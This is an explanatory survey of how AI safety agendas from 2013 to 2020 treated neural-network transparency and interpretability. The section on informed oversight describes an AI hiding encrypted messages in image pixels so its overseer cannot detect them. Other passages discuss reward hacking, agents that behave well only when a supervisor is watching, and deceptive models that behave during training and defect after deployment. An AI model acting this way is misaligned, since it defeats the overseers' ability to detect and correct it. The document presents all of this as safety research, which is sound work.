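# Transparency and interpretability as an open problem in AI safety, 2017 to 2019

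## What did it mean to call a neural network opaque?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends mainly on a large set of numbers chosen by an automatic process called training. In the first half of the 2010s, such networks overtook other methods at recognizing objects in photographs, and engineers began to build them into cars and medical software. People called neural networks opaque, or "black boxes", because engineers could measure how often a network gave the right answer but could not explain in any detail how it arrived at one. In the years after researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI and elsewhere published the agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, several groups concerned with AI safety listed this opacity among the unsolved problems.

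Opacity in this sense meant that researchers did not know what the numbers in a network meant, even though they had full access to the networks they studied. This is different from secrecy, where a company keeps a network's numbers to itself.

### Neurons, weights and layers

A network consists of neurons, and each neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds the results together and passes the total through a simple function. In most image networks of the period this function was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. Take a neuron with three inputs and the weights 0.5, −1 and 0.4. (Real neurons usually add a constant too, which does not matter here.) When the inputs are 2, 1 and 3, the calculation is

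ReLU(0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 + 0.4 × 3) = ReLU(1.2) = 1.2

and when they are 2, 3 and 1 the total is −1.6, so the neuron outputs 0. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe an input with a positive weight as one that excites the neuron, and an input with a negative weight as one that inhibits it.

Neurons sit in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The first layer of an image classifier receives the red, green and blue values of each pixel, and the last gives a score to each possible label. The layers in between are called hidden layers. Most image networks of the time were convolutional, meaning they ran the same detectors at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes the activations of a hidden layer as a cube.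 Two of its dimensions give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel, which is the detector that produced the activation. Researchers often use "neuron" for a whole channel as well as for the unit at a single position, so two counts of the neurons in one network can differ by a factor of several hundred.

The three weights in the example and all the activations are visible, but the neuron's function depends on what its inputs represent. If they come from a wheel detector, a fur detector and a window detector, the neuron is a crude car detector that fur can switch off. The same arithmetic would serve a different function if the inputs came from detectors for three colors. In a real network, the inputs are unlabeled activations from the previous layer, and their meaning depends in turn on the layer before that. Only the first layer avoids this problem, because its weights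 apply directly to colors.

Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compared interpreting a neural network's weights to reverse engineering a compiled program, which consists of machine instructions without the readable source code. The weights correspond to the instructions, and the analyst has to work out names for the variables. They added that people who study artificial networks already have a list of the connection strengths, which neuroscientists would very much like to have for a brain.

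A feature is a property of the input that some part of a network responds to, such as a curve or a floppy ear. That part may be a single neuron or a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer.

### InceptionV1

Researchers had looked inside several kinds of network by then, but Chris Olah and colleagues, first at Google Brain and then at OpenAI, concentrated on one image classifier, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes it as 22 layers deep, counting only layers with parameters (the weights and other numbers learned in training). The paper's layer-by-layer figures add up to about 6.8 million parameters. That was small even in 2014. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest two years before InceptionV1 did, had 60 million, according to *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018).

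InceptionV1 sorts pictures into 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Some classes are as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. The team trained the network on about 1.2 million images. A single copy, given one crop of each picture, left the correct label out of its five highest-scoring labels about 10 percent of the time. The team won the 2014 contest with an error of 6.67 percent, which it reached by averaging the scores of seven copies over 144 crops of each picture.

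Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) gives a rough account of what the layers of InceptionV1 detect, starting with edges and moving through textures and patterns to parts of objects. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also used InceptionV1, because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, and the researchers were still trying to find out why. Findings from it might therefore not hold for other networks.

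### Why there was no design to consult

A computer set the network's 6.8 million weights by repeating one procedure. It runs labeled images through the network, measures how far the scores are from the right labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It does this for the whole collection of images, many times over. Szegedy and colleagues chose the layout of the layers, the images and how fast the weights changed, but not what any hidden neuron would detect. Nobody at Google specified a floppy-ear detector, yet the network turned out to have several, which seem to respond to slightly different degrees of droop. Even for the layout, which the team had designed, they wrote that it was still questionable whether the principles behind it were the source of the network's quality.

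Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0* turned this into a general account of a new kind of programming. In his analogy, the training data and the rough skeleton of the network are the source code, and training compiles them into a finished program that works well, though it is very hard to tell how. This description still holds. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that developers design the rules of training, but nobody designs the behaviors that emerge from it.

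Safety engineers noticed early that neural networks lacked a design they could inspect, because their methods start from one. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examined the standard for safety-critical software in cars, which relies on each component having a full specification that engineers can check every stage of the work against. A neural network has a set of training examples instead, and such a set is always incomplete. Engineers could not write the missing specification themselves, because nobody can completely define what a pedestrian looks like, which is why they wanted a trained network in the first place. Salay and colleagues could suggest only a partial specification, such as a rule that pedestrians are under nine feet tall. They also warned that retraining on slightly different data can arbitrarily rearrange a network's internal structure, so an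 engineer who had understood one version might have to start again with the next.

### Reading code and testing behavior

An engineer can read an ordinary program to find out what it will do in a new situation. Olah and Schubert, writing for OpenAI in 2019, said that engineers can check every path through an important program before releasing it, and may even prove it correct, but were much less able to examine a neural network this way. Few large programs are checked so thoroughly, but the names, comments and structure that programmers leave make even a partial reading useful. A reader learns very little from the short code that runs a neural network, because it is mostly multiplication, addition and ReLU, and every picture goes through the same steps.

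That leaves testing, which covers only the inputs somebody has tried. InceptionV1 takes in images of 224 by 224 pixels, with three color values per pixel. At 256 levels per value, the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits, and the contest had 100,000 test images. Nearly all the possible images are noise, and it doesn't matter what a classifier does with them, but nobody can list the images that do matter.

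*The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) argues that testing gives only a lower bound on the number of inputs on which a system fails. A tester who finds ten such inputs knows that there are at least ten, but security requires an upper bound, which more tests can't provide. That takes verification, a convincing argument that the system will not misbehave across a very broad range of circumstances. Goodfellow and Papernot wrote, "We should verify, but so far we only know how to test." The first verification tool for neural networks had handled fewer than a dozen hidden neurons. Later tools handled much larger networks, but they established only that the label stays the same for small changes to one chosen picture, and some relied on assumptions that an attacker could violate.

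A test can also miss a model's fault because the test has the same fault. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) recounts the case of a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. In the hospital records, those patients had died less often because they had been treated more aggressively. The model would have passed a test on more records from the same hospitals, but using it to decide whom to treat first would have put asthma patients in danger.

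Not every system needs to be understood. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) point out that people rely on machines that sort mail by postal code without asking for explanations, either because errors do little harm or because long use has shown that the system works. They think the need arises when engineers cannot write down everything they want from a system. Safety is one of their examples, since nobody can list every way a complex system might fail.

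### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Researchers widely agreed that people should be able to understand neural networks, but they used several terms for this without settling what the terms meant. Lipton complained that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning, and distinguished two ideas it covered, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how a model works. A post-hoc explanation, such as a caption or a heat map, is produced after the decision, and may be useful to people even if it reveals little about the mechanism, but it may also be plausible and wrong.

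Lipton considers several senses of transparency. In the strictest, a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. InceptionV1 was designed to a budget of 1.5 billion multiplications and additions per picture, which would take a person about 47 years at one a second without sleep. A weaker sense requires each part of the model to have an intuitive explanation, which is closer to what the people studying InceptionV1's neurons hoped for. Transparency can also mean understanding the training procedure, for instance by proving that it always reaches the same solution. Lipton notes that simple methods are not automatically transparent, since a sufficiently unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

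Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as the ability to explain something to a human in understandable terms. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) collects other definitions, including Miller's, the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision, and Kim's, the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's decisions. A system can meet Kim's definition without meeting Miller's, since someone who has watched it for long enough may predict its decisions well without knowing their cause. "Explainability" was an even looser term. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) lists both transparency and post-hoc explanation as aims of the work.

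The safety agendas mostly used the term "transparency" for the property of a system that lets people find out how it works inside and why it does what it does. Interpretability here means research that tries to make trained networks understandable to people. One of its methods, feature visualization, uses optimization to make an image that strongly activates a chosen part of a network. Another, attribution, estimates how much each part of an input or hidden layer contributed to an output. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) remark in *Feature Visualization* that the vocabulary was so unsettled that some earlier papers had used "feature visualization" to mean attribution.

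### Knowledge gaps

A knowledge gap is a shortfall that exists because nobody knows how to do something. It differs from neglect, where people know how but choose not to, perhaps because of the cost. A law or a bigger budget can fix neglect fairly directly, but for a knowledge gap it can at most fund research that might not succeed.

In 2017, carmakers could have both neglected known ways to check a neural network and lacked others they needed. The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 lists 75 software techniques, 34 of them for individual components, and Salay and colleagues checked which ones would work on a neural network. Some apply unchanged. Engineers can test a network at boundary values, or deliberately break some of its links to see what happens, so a carmaker that skipped these tests would have been neglecting a known method. A walk-through, in which reviewers go through a component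 step by step, does not work as it stands, because even diligent reviewers cannot follow what the network is doing.

Opacity can be partly a choice and partly a limit of what anyone knows how to build. Karpathy expected engineers in many fields to choose between a 90 percent accurate model they understand and a 99 percent accurate one they do not. A firm that picks the second is responsible for part of the opacity, because it turned down a transparent option. But it cannot choose a model that is both understood and 99 percent accurate if nobody knows how to build one. Researchers have since trained language models with most of their weights set to zero so that people can trace the remaining connections, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters is still a challenge.

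InceptionV1 is a clearer case, because the researchers had every weight and spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons. Yet in his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah still held that no human understood any non-trivial neural network, and he challenged the field to fully understand just one.

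## Where did the early safety agendas put transparency?

From 2013 on, researchers worried about AI safety published agendas of problems they wanted solved before AI became much more powerful. Most of these agendas mentioned transparency or something close to it, but they differed on whether it was a safety problem, a tool for solving other problems, or a neighboring subject.

### Two early statements of the problem

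In 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies risks from advanced AI, published a post called *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. The post summarizes what MIRI took to be a common view, that testing a system from outside gives some confidence in it, but inspecting the inside gives people further ways to check it. It also describes the trade-off between accuracy and understanding that Karpathy later quantified, with neural networks at the more accurate end and decision trees, rule systems and linear models at the more understandable end. MIRI quoted Margaret Boden, who had already asked in 1977 for programs to be "intelligible and explicit" so that control would stay in human hands.

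MIRI counted logic-based AI among the more transparent methods. Programmers usually write such a system's knowledge by hand as logical statements with precise meanings, and a reader can check whether any of them conflict. MIRI considered the human brain mostly a black box, and said that a complete computer copy of one, if someone could have built it then, would be too, even though every bit of it could be searched. Researchers had the same problem with InceptionV1 on a much smaller scale.

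MIRI's 2013 post suggested that people who wanted safe AI could invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways to make opaque methods more transparent. The first option soon looked less realistic because neural networks kept improving. By 2016 MIRI had started a project on the assumption that future AI would probably resemble the machine learning of the day. That left making neural networks transparent, but the 2013 post could cite only early work on this. Some researchers had tried to extract readable rules from trained networks, using methods that MIRI called fairly primitive. A footnote mentioned another technique, finding the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron, which is the idea behind feature visualization.

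MIRI also doubted that anyone knew how to compare the transparency of two systems. A logic-based system with 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them) with 200 nodes. With 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes, the Bayesian network might be more transparent, because an engineer can at least query the network for the probability of a given statement. It was also unclear how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the interface people use to inspect it.

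In *Issues Concerning AI Transparency*, a set of slides from May 2016, the machine learning researcher Tom Dietterich gave four reasons for wanting transparency (Dietterich, 2016). People need grounds to trust AI in high-stakes uses such as surgical robots and power grids. People who work with an AI system need to know what it can and cannot do, and AI systems that collaborate need similar models of each other. Transparency also matters for software engineering, because somebody has to find and fix the faults in a trained system.

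Dietterich was not sure that people would use explanations. In the 1980s, companies selling expert systems found that customers insisted on an explanation facility but then didn't use it. People were surprisingly willing to trust a system after a little experience with it. Dietterich suggested that they assumed the system worked from broad principles, when it actually relied on thousands of memorized cases.

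The slides list seven open issues, some of which cast doubt on whether full transparency is possible. Some of what an AI system knows may have no short description, just as some theorems may have no short proof. In that case, any explanation brief enough for a person to follow would leave something out. Dietterich also asked how to ensure that an explanation is faithful to the actual mechanism. One idea was to let a user edit the explanation, for example by deleting a feature, and check whether the classifier changes in the right way. Another issue was how to grade explanations. Dietterich put two question marks after "user satisfaction" and listed stricter measures, such as whether the user can predict what the system will do and knows when not to trust it. These measures require studies with human subjects, which are expensive.

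### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

The best-known agenda of the period appeared less than a month after Dietterich's slides. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design. They chose five problems and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot:

- avoiding negative side effects, such as knocking over a vase because that makes the cleaning faster
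- avoiding reward hacking, such as covering up a mess instead of removing it
- scalable oversight, or doing the right thing when the robot cannot ask people about every object it might throw away
- safe exploration, which rules out experiments such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet
- robustness to distributional shift, for instance when a robot trained in an office has to work on a factory floor.

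*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) puts transparency near the end, under "Related Problems in Safety", rather than among its five main problems. That section gives one line each to six themes: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. The line on transparency reads, "How can we understand what complicated ML systems are doing?" and has four citations, at least two of them to work by co-author Chris Olah. Olah's post announcing the paper on Google's research blog, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), lists the same five problems and does not mention transparency.

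"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" presented transparency as one of six themes on which other people were already working, separately from the work on accidents. This is surprising, because Chris Olah, who shared the lead authorship with Dario Amodei, was already working on visualizing neural networks and later argued that such work could help make AI safe. Still, the paper described research on all six themes as having "both urgency and great promise", and noted that many of them overlapped with accidents.

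The way the paper sorts its problems probably explains much of this. Amodei and colleagues classified accidents by what had gone wrong. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective, or may have the right one but be unable to check it often enough, or the system may behave badly because it learned from poor data or because the world has changed since. Opacity does not fit this scheme because it is not itself a way of causing harm. It does make other failures harder to notice, and many of the failures in the paper are hard to notice. Amodei and colleagues were especially worried about systems that make confident mistakes on unfamiliar data without giving any sign of it.

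"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also focused on problems that were ready for experiments, which again favored problems where progress could be scored. For distributional shift, it proposed training a speech recognizer on a standard dataset and checking whether its confidence matches its accuracy on noisy or accented speech. A researcher can score such a system by counting errors. As Dietterich's issues show, nobody had a comparable way to score how well people understood a network.

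The paper also uses "transparency" in another sense. One of its proposals for avoiding side effects is to encourage "goal transparency", meaning that an outside observer can easily infer what an agent is trying to do. The method would treat the agent's actions as a coded message about its goal and train the agent so that the message can be decoded accurately. Actions with many side effects might be harder to decode, in which case the agent would learn to avoid them. This would make the agent's behavior easier to interpret, but the network producing it could stay as opaque as before.

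### Informed oversight

MIRI's own machine learning agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), followed in July 2016 and gave transparency a clearer role. The third of its eight research topics was informed oversight, the problem of training a reinforcement learning system to take actions that help an intelligent overseer judge its performance accurately. Such a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and the overseer could be a person or another AI system.

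Taylor and colleagues argued that the problem can remain even when the overseer is smarter than the system, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. For example, a system rewarded by a human reader for writing original novels might do well by rewording an existing one, even if it is much less intelligent than the reader. The reader would notice the copying with both books side by side, but would first have to find the original.

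Their other example is less realistic but shows the difficulty more clearly. System A draws pictures of cats, and system B has to make sure that A is not hiding messages to system C in them. The color of each pixel is a number, and changing its last binary digit makes no visible difference. In a picture without a hidden message, those last digits would be random. But A can encrypt a message with C's public key and store it there, and an encrypted message also looks random to anyone without C's private key. B therefore cannot tell which pictures contain messages, however intelligent it is.

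B fails in this example because it can inspect only the pictures. If it could follow the computation inside A, it might detect the encryption. Taylor and colleagues hoped transparency could similarly let an overseer evaluate a system's internal reasons for a decision, not just the decision itself. They therefore reviewed recent work on transparency under the topic of informed oversight rather than as a separate topic.

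The review covers several approaches. Some researchers had visualized what neural networks learn, using techniques that Taylor and colleagues called preliminary. Others treated the system as a black box and fitted a simple formula to its behavior around a single input, to find which features of that input mattered most. It was unclear whether such methods would work for highly capable systems. Still others built models designed to be transparent, such as short lists of rules for medical predictions.

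Taylor and colleagues called more transparent systems "a good first step" toward overseeing complex AI. They found no work on systems capable enough to manipulate or get around their supervisors. They added that much work remained before researchers would know what kind of guarantee to ask for. This is a larger gap than the lack of a method, since researchers need to be able to state the guarantee before they can tell whether a method provides it.

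The solution they discussed at most length does not involve looking inside the network. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, had suggested training a system to produce a report along with each action. If the action is writing a story, the report might list the books the story borrows from, and training would reward the system for an informative report even when the information lowers the story's score. The difficulty is choosing what the report should contain. A list of books would expose plagiarism but not a hidden message, and nobody knew what form of report would also expose misbehavior that nobody had anticipated.

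*Informed oversight*, an encyclopedia entry, also gives an argument against relying on transparency here. It considers letting the overseer see the agent's thought processes, so that the overseer can judge an action with all the information the agent has. But the overseer would then have to understand something about how the agent's mind is built, and the entry favors a solution that assumes little about this. A method for reading one kind of network might be useless for the next kind, while a good training scheme could apply to both. But no such general scheme existed either.

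MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* returned to the problem for a wider audience in 2017, listing the difficulty of evaluating a system's actions first among six problems with highly capable AI. The speaker summed up informed oversight as making it easier "to interpret and assess" what machine learning systems do. This is close to interpretability, but the aim is different. A person could understand a network's layers quite well and still be unable to tell whether a novel it wrote was plagiarized. A system could also report its plagiarism honestly even if no one understood its network.

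### Monitoring, assurance and trust

Other groups treated transparency as part of supervising finished systems. Richard Mallah wrote *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, as input for its January 2017 conference. Mallah borrowed heavily from *Concrete Problems* and both of MIRI's agendas, and arranged well over a hundred topics in a tree. Transparency and interpretability appear in the chapter on control, as parts of "monitoring". Mallah claimed only that monitoring could help people understand "to a degree" what an agent is doing, why, and what alternatives it has considered.

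The document separates the transparency of white boxes, which people can look inside, from the interpretability of black boxes, where people can only vary the inputs and watch the outputs. Mallah put the visualization of neural networks under white boxes and called it a large need with a growing set of proposed solutions. So a network whose weights are available counts as a white box here, even if it is hard to understand.

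Several of the gaps that Mallah listed would remain even if researchers could read a network perfectly. An operator needs enough information to make a decision without being overwhelmed, and the right amount probably differs from one use to another. A system might sometimes have to give up some accuracy to produce an interpretable report. Automated explanations often report correlations, but the operator needs to know which factor caused the decision. Transparency can also create a security problem, since someone who can see a system's objective or its method of explanation may be able to game it.

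The conference took place at Asilomar in California and led to the Asilomar principles, 23 short statements about how people should develop and use AI. Two of them concern transparency. One is that if an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why. The other is that an autonomous system involved in a court's decision should provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. Neither principle includes a method for meeting its requirement, so they do little to close a knowledge gap.

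DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, at first left interpretability out of its list of safety problems, then included it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small test environments for eight safety problems. In each, an agent moves one step at a time on a grid of at most ten by ten cells and collects a reward. Every environment also has a performance function, a second score that measures what the researchers want and that the agent never sees. In one environment, the agent can take a shortcut across a forbidden cell but is punished for it only when a supervisor is present. The researchers want the agent to avoid the cell whether or not the supervisor is there.

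Leike and colleagues said they left out interpretability, formal verification and a few other problems because these were harder to turn into gridworlds, not because they thought them unimportant. Interpretability was harder because the performance function measures what the agent does, so two agents that take the same steps get the same score, even if people understand one completely and the other not at all.

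Yet the environment with the supervisor also shows why one might want to look inside an agent. The researchers compared the problem to the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. A capable agent could likewise learn to behave well only when tested. In the gridworld, the researchers can catch this because they control when the supervisor is present and can compare the agent's behavior with and without it. Outside the laboratory, a tester may not know how the agent distinguishes a test from real use.

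The gridworlds paper sorts safety problems into two groups. In specification problems, the reward differs from what the designers want. In robustness problems, the two are identical but the agent still has trouble, for instance because its surroundings have changed. When DeepMind's safety researchers started a blog in September 2018, they added a third group, assurance. Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, announced the new division and quoted Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, who proposed it. They expected their views to change but thought the three areas broad enough to be useful. Assurance concerns people's ability to understand and control a system while it operates, so it can include interpretability, which had not fitted into a gridworld. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, later used the same three categories in an overview of AI safety.

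Two months after the blog post, DeepMind researchers gave interpretability a similar role in a plan for building agents that do what their users intend. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed training a model to predict which outcomes a user would approve of and using its predictions as the reward for an agent. Once the agent is trained, its developers need evidence that it is safe to use. The paper names five ways to get this evidence: design choices, testing, interpretability, formal verification and theoretical guarantees.

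The plan may depend on interpretability more than this place in the list suggests. Leike and colleagues argued that separating the reward from the agent's behavior helps because anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is trying to achieve. But in their plan the reward function is itself a trained model, and in the experiments they built on, that model was usually a deep neural network. Understanding it would mean solving the same problem that nobody had solved for InceptionV1. The alternative is to judge the reward model by its outputs, which means relying on testing again.

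Leike and colleagues also offered an answer to MIRI's worry about actions that are hard to judge, and their answer does not require looking inside the network. They assumed that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. When an outcome is too complex for a person to evaluate, agents trained earlier would help. MIRI's plagiarism example is a counterexample to the assumption. An assistant that could search every published novel would solve that case, but it would not help with the encrypted message.

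By 2020 interpretability had also entered proposals for holding AI companies to account. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how developers can make claims that outsiders can verify, lists interpretability second among its software mechanisms, after audit trails. A separate list of institutional mechanisms contains outside audits, "red team" attempts to make a system fail, rewards for reporting bias or safety flaws, and sharing information about incidents. The report is concerned with outsiders who want to know whether a developer's claims are true, whereas MIRI had in mind an overseer who wants to know whether a system is deceiving them.

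### Did the agendas list transparency as unsolved?

Only one of the general lists from these years made something like transparency a main entry. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) surveyed research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people at a wide variety of mental tasks. It grouped the problems from earlier agendas into seven clusters. The sixth is "intelligibility", or how to build agents whose decisions people can understand.

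In their survey, Everitt and colleagues compared the problems in nine agendas and bodies of work, and traced intelligibility to only two of them, MIRI's informed oversight and the topic of explainable decisions in an agenda from the University of California, Berkeley. They wrote that the connection to AGI had "all but vanished" in the Berkeley agenda. Their review of progress on intelligibility takes up one paragraph, compared with about four pages on the problem of giving an AI system the right goals.

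Everitt and colleagues call it "infamously hard" to understand exactly what a deep network has learned, and then list some recent progress. Their examples include Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's article on feature visualization, and Psychlab, in which DeepMind ran tests from psychology on its agents in a simulated world and found a simple way to improve one of them. Psychlab is a careful way to study behavior without examining neurons. Everitt and colleagues could count it as progress because "intelligibility" covers any means of understanding an agent's decisions.

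The table compares the agendas in order of publication.

| Agenda | Year | Word used | Place in the list | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, post on safety-critical systems | 2013 | transparency | the whole post | a way to make AI more reliable |
| Dietterich | 2016 | transparency | the whole talk | a problem with seven open issues |
| Amodei and colleagues | 2016 | transparency | outside the five problems, fifth of six related themes | a neighboring subject |
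| Taylor and colleagues | 2016 | transparency | within informed oversight, third of eight topics | a tool for overseers |
| Future of Life Institute | 2017 | transparency, interpretability | within monitoring, in the chapter on control | a tool for operators |
| Asilomar principles | 2017 | transparency | two of 23 principles | a requirement |
| Leike and colleagues, gridworlds | 2017 | interpretability | left out of the eight problems | a problem too hard to specify as a gridworld |
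| Everitt and colleagues | 2018 | intelligibility | sixth of seven clusters | a problem in its own right |
| DeepMind's safety blog | 2018 | assurance | one of three areas | part of understanding and controlling systems in use |
| Leike and colleagues, reward modeling | 2018 | interpretability | third of five ways to build trust | evidence that training worked |
| *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* | 2020 | interpretability | second among the software mechanisms | a way to check developers' claims |

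Safety researchers listed transparency as an unsolved problem, and those who reviewed the existing methods called them primitive, preliminary or a first step. Most of the researchers, however, wanted transparency for the sake of something else, usually oversight or trust. *Concrete Problems*, which many machine learning researchers read as the list of what to work on, left transparency to others.

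Transparency's low place in these lists is weak evidence of how much the researchers cared about it. Olah gave interpretability a single line but spent the following years working on it, and Leike and colleagues said explicitly that they had omitted it for practical reasons. The placement is better evidence of how poorly anyone could define the problem. Researchers could start on side effects and unsafe exploration at once, because they could stage both in a small simulated world and score the results. For transparency, MIRI did not know how to compare two systems, Dietterich did not know how to grade an explanation cheaply, and Taylor and colleagues did not know what guarantee to ask for. The agendas therefore describe a problem for which researchers lacked both a solution and a way to test one.

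Later lists have varied in the same way, some giving transparency its own entry and others treating it as support for oversight and monitoring.

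## What would a solution have had to do?

The agendas gave little detail about what anyone would do with a network they understood. Chris Olah, then head of OpenAI's interpretability group, the Clarity team, had a fuller answer by 2019. Safety researcher Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long discussions with Olah.

Hubinger warned that the post was an interpretation and might not match Olah's views. Olah commented that it was "pretty accurate", but gave much of the credit to colleagues and to the researchers around Distill, an online journal Olah had founded for this kind of work. Olah added that some of them would disagree about safety.

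### Four uses

Olah considered auditing the most important use of interpretability. Before releasing a model, its developers would examine it with every tool they had to see what it had learned. If it had learned to pursue a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they would throw it away and train another. Hubinger called this a mulligan, after the free second shot golfers sometimes allow each other. Ideally, developers would audit throughout development, to find problems well before release.

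The Clarity team used an auditing game to measure progress. One researcher changes a trained network, for instance so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher, the auditor, receives only the changed network and has to work out exactly what the change was. The auditor can use interpretability tools but can't look at the pictures the network gets wrong, because that would turn the game into ordinary testing. The auditor's answer is either right or wrong, so the game provided a way to score understanding, which the agendas had lacked. The game is easier than a real audit in one respect, since the auditor knows there is a fault to find.

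The next requirement was to help researchers design networks deliberately. In 2019 they mostly improved networks by trying many changes and keeping whatever raised the score on a benchmark. With better tools, they might understand why a network worked and so better predict when it would fail. Olah also expected that once partial understanding became normal, engineers would start to notice how much they did not know, as bridge builders would after seeing a proper structural analysis.

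Olah gave an example in the comments that shows both the promise and the difficulty of using interpretability to design better networks. A researcher typically learns from an experiment only whether the error went up or down, which is one or two bits of information, and could learn far more by looking inside the network. InceptionV1 has a cluster of neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature, so a designer who wanted a network to handle curvature better might add neurons there. But while the Clarity team was working this out, someone else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results.

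Deliberate design could also make AI more powerful sooner, and one reader worried that people might learn enough to build capable systems but not enough to build safe ones. Olah was willing to take the risk because both the danger and the benefit depend on design based on understanding beating trial and error. If it doesn't, auditing will still be useful. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI safety research, thought the worry too clever, since in nearly every field people build things that do what they want by understanding how those things work.

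Olah's third use was to give a network feedback on how it reaches its outputs, much as teachers ask students to show their work. Olah and colleagues had proposed this in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* for goals too subtle to write down as a formula. People who rate only a network's outputs may miss a fault that rarely appears during training, or one, such as discrimination, that slightly affects many decisions. If they could also rate the process, training might produce networks that make the right decisions for the right reasons. The Clarity team was also working on "model diffing", a way to compare two networks by the concepts they use. An overseer could apply it to successive versions of one network to see how training changes it.

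The last and most unusual use was microscope AI. Nick Cammarata coined the term, and the idea owes much to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen. Researchers would train a network only to make predictions, rather than to act in the world, and then look inside it to find out what it had learned. People would decide how to use that knowledge. Google Translate, for example, gives its users translations, while a microscope would give them access to everything the network had learned about language. Olah agreed that microscopes probably could not compete with agents, and he placed most of his hopes in the other three uses.

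Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, suggested the game of Go as a test. By then there were freely available programs stronger than AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that had beaten the best human players. People had learned a lot from the programs' moves and from their estimates of who was winning. But Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that came from looking inside one, though it was unclear whether anyone had tried very hard. Other readers pointed out that somebody still has to train the microscope, and that nobody knew whether training a very capable predictor would be safe.

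### Guarantees about the worst case

Paul Christiano had come to interpretability for a different reason in February 2018. He wanted some assurance about how a powerful system would behave in the worst case, because a system that works well on average can still do irreversible damage if it fails once. For this purpose, he was less concerned with ordinary mistakes than with failures in which a system uses its intelligence to do harm.

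Christiano considered two other ways to get this assurance. Developers can train an adversary, a second system that searches for inputs on which the first one fails, but the adversary may miss some. If finding the Nth failure took 2<sup>N</sup> seconds, the twentieth would take about 12 days and the fortieth about 35,000 years, yet the fortieth might occur in use much sooner. Formal verification could rule out every such failure, but it requires a precise definition of unacceptable behavior, which nobody knows how to write.

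Someone who can look inside the network does not have to guess the input. Christiano argued that training shapes only the parts of a network that do something during training. Any part clever enough to cause harm deliberately must therefore already be active on the training data, and an inspector could find it there without knowing which input would later trigger the harm. As an illustration, Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The aliens might conclude from behavior alone that these people will always solve any problem they are given. If the aliens could read their minds, they might discover that the people work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a chance to escape.

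Inspectors who follow Christiano's argument know where to look, but they may not understand what they find, especially if the network is smarter than they are. He hoped that people working with AI assistants could stay ahead of the systems they were checking.

Hubinger developed these ideas in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). In this method the adversary does not have to produce an actual input that makes the model misbehave. It only has to describe a kind of situation, and an overseer then estimates a penalty:

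penalty = P(the situation arises in use) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given the situation)

Training pushes the model to keep this penalty low even for the worst description the adversary can find. But the overseer has to estimate the second probability for situations that nobody can set up, which requires knowing how the model works inside. Hubinger therefore called transparency the core problem and thought the method had little chance of working without it.

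### Why a deceptive model is the hardest case

A deceptive model, in Hubinger's sense, behaves well during training so that training will not change it, but aims to do something else after deployment. In 2019 this was a theoretical concern about systems close to AGI.

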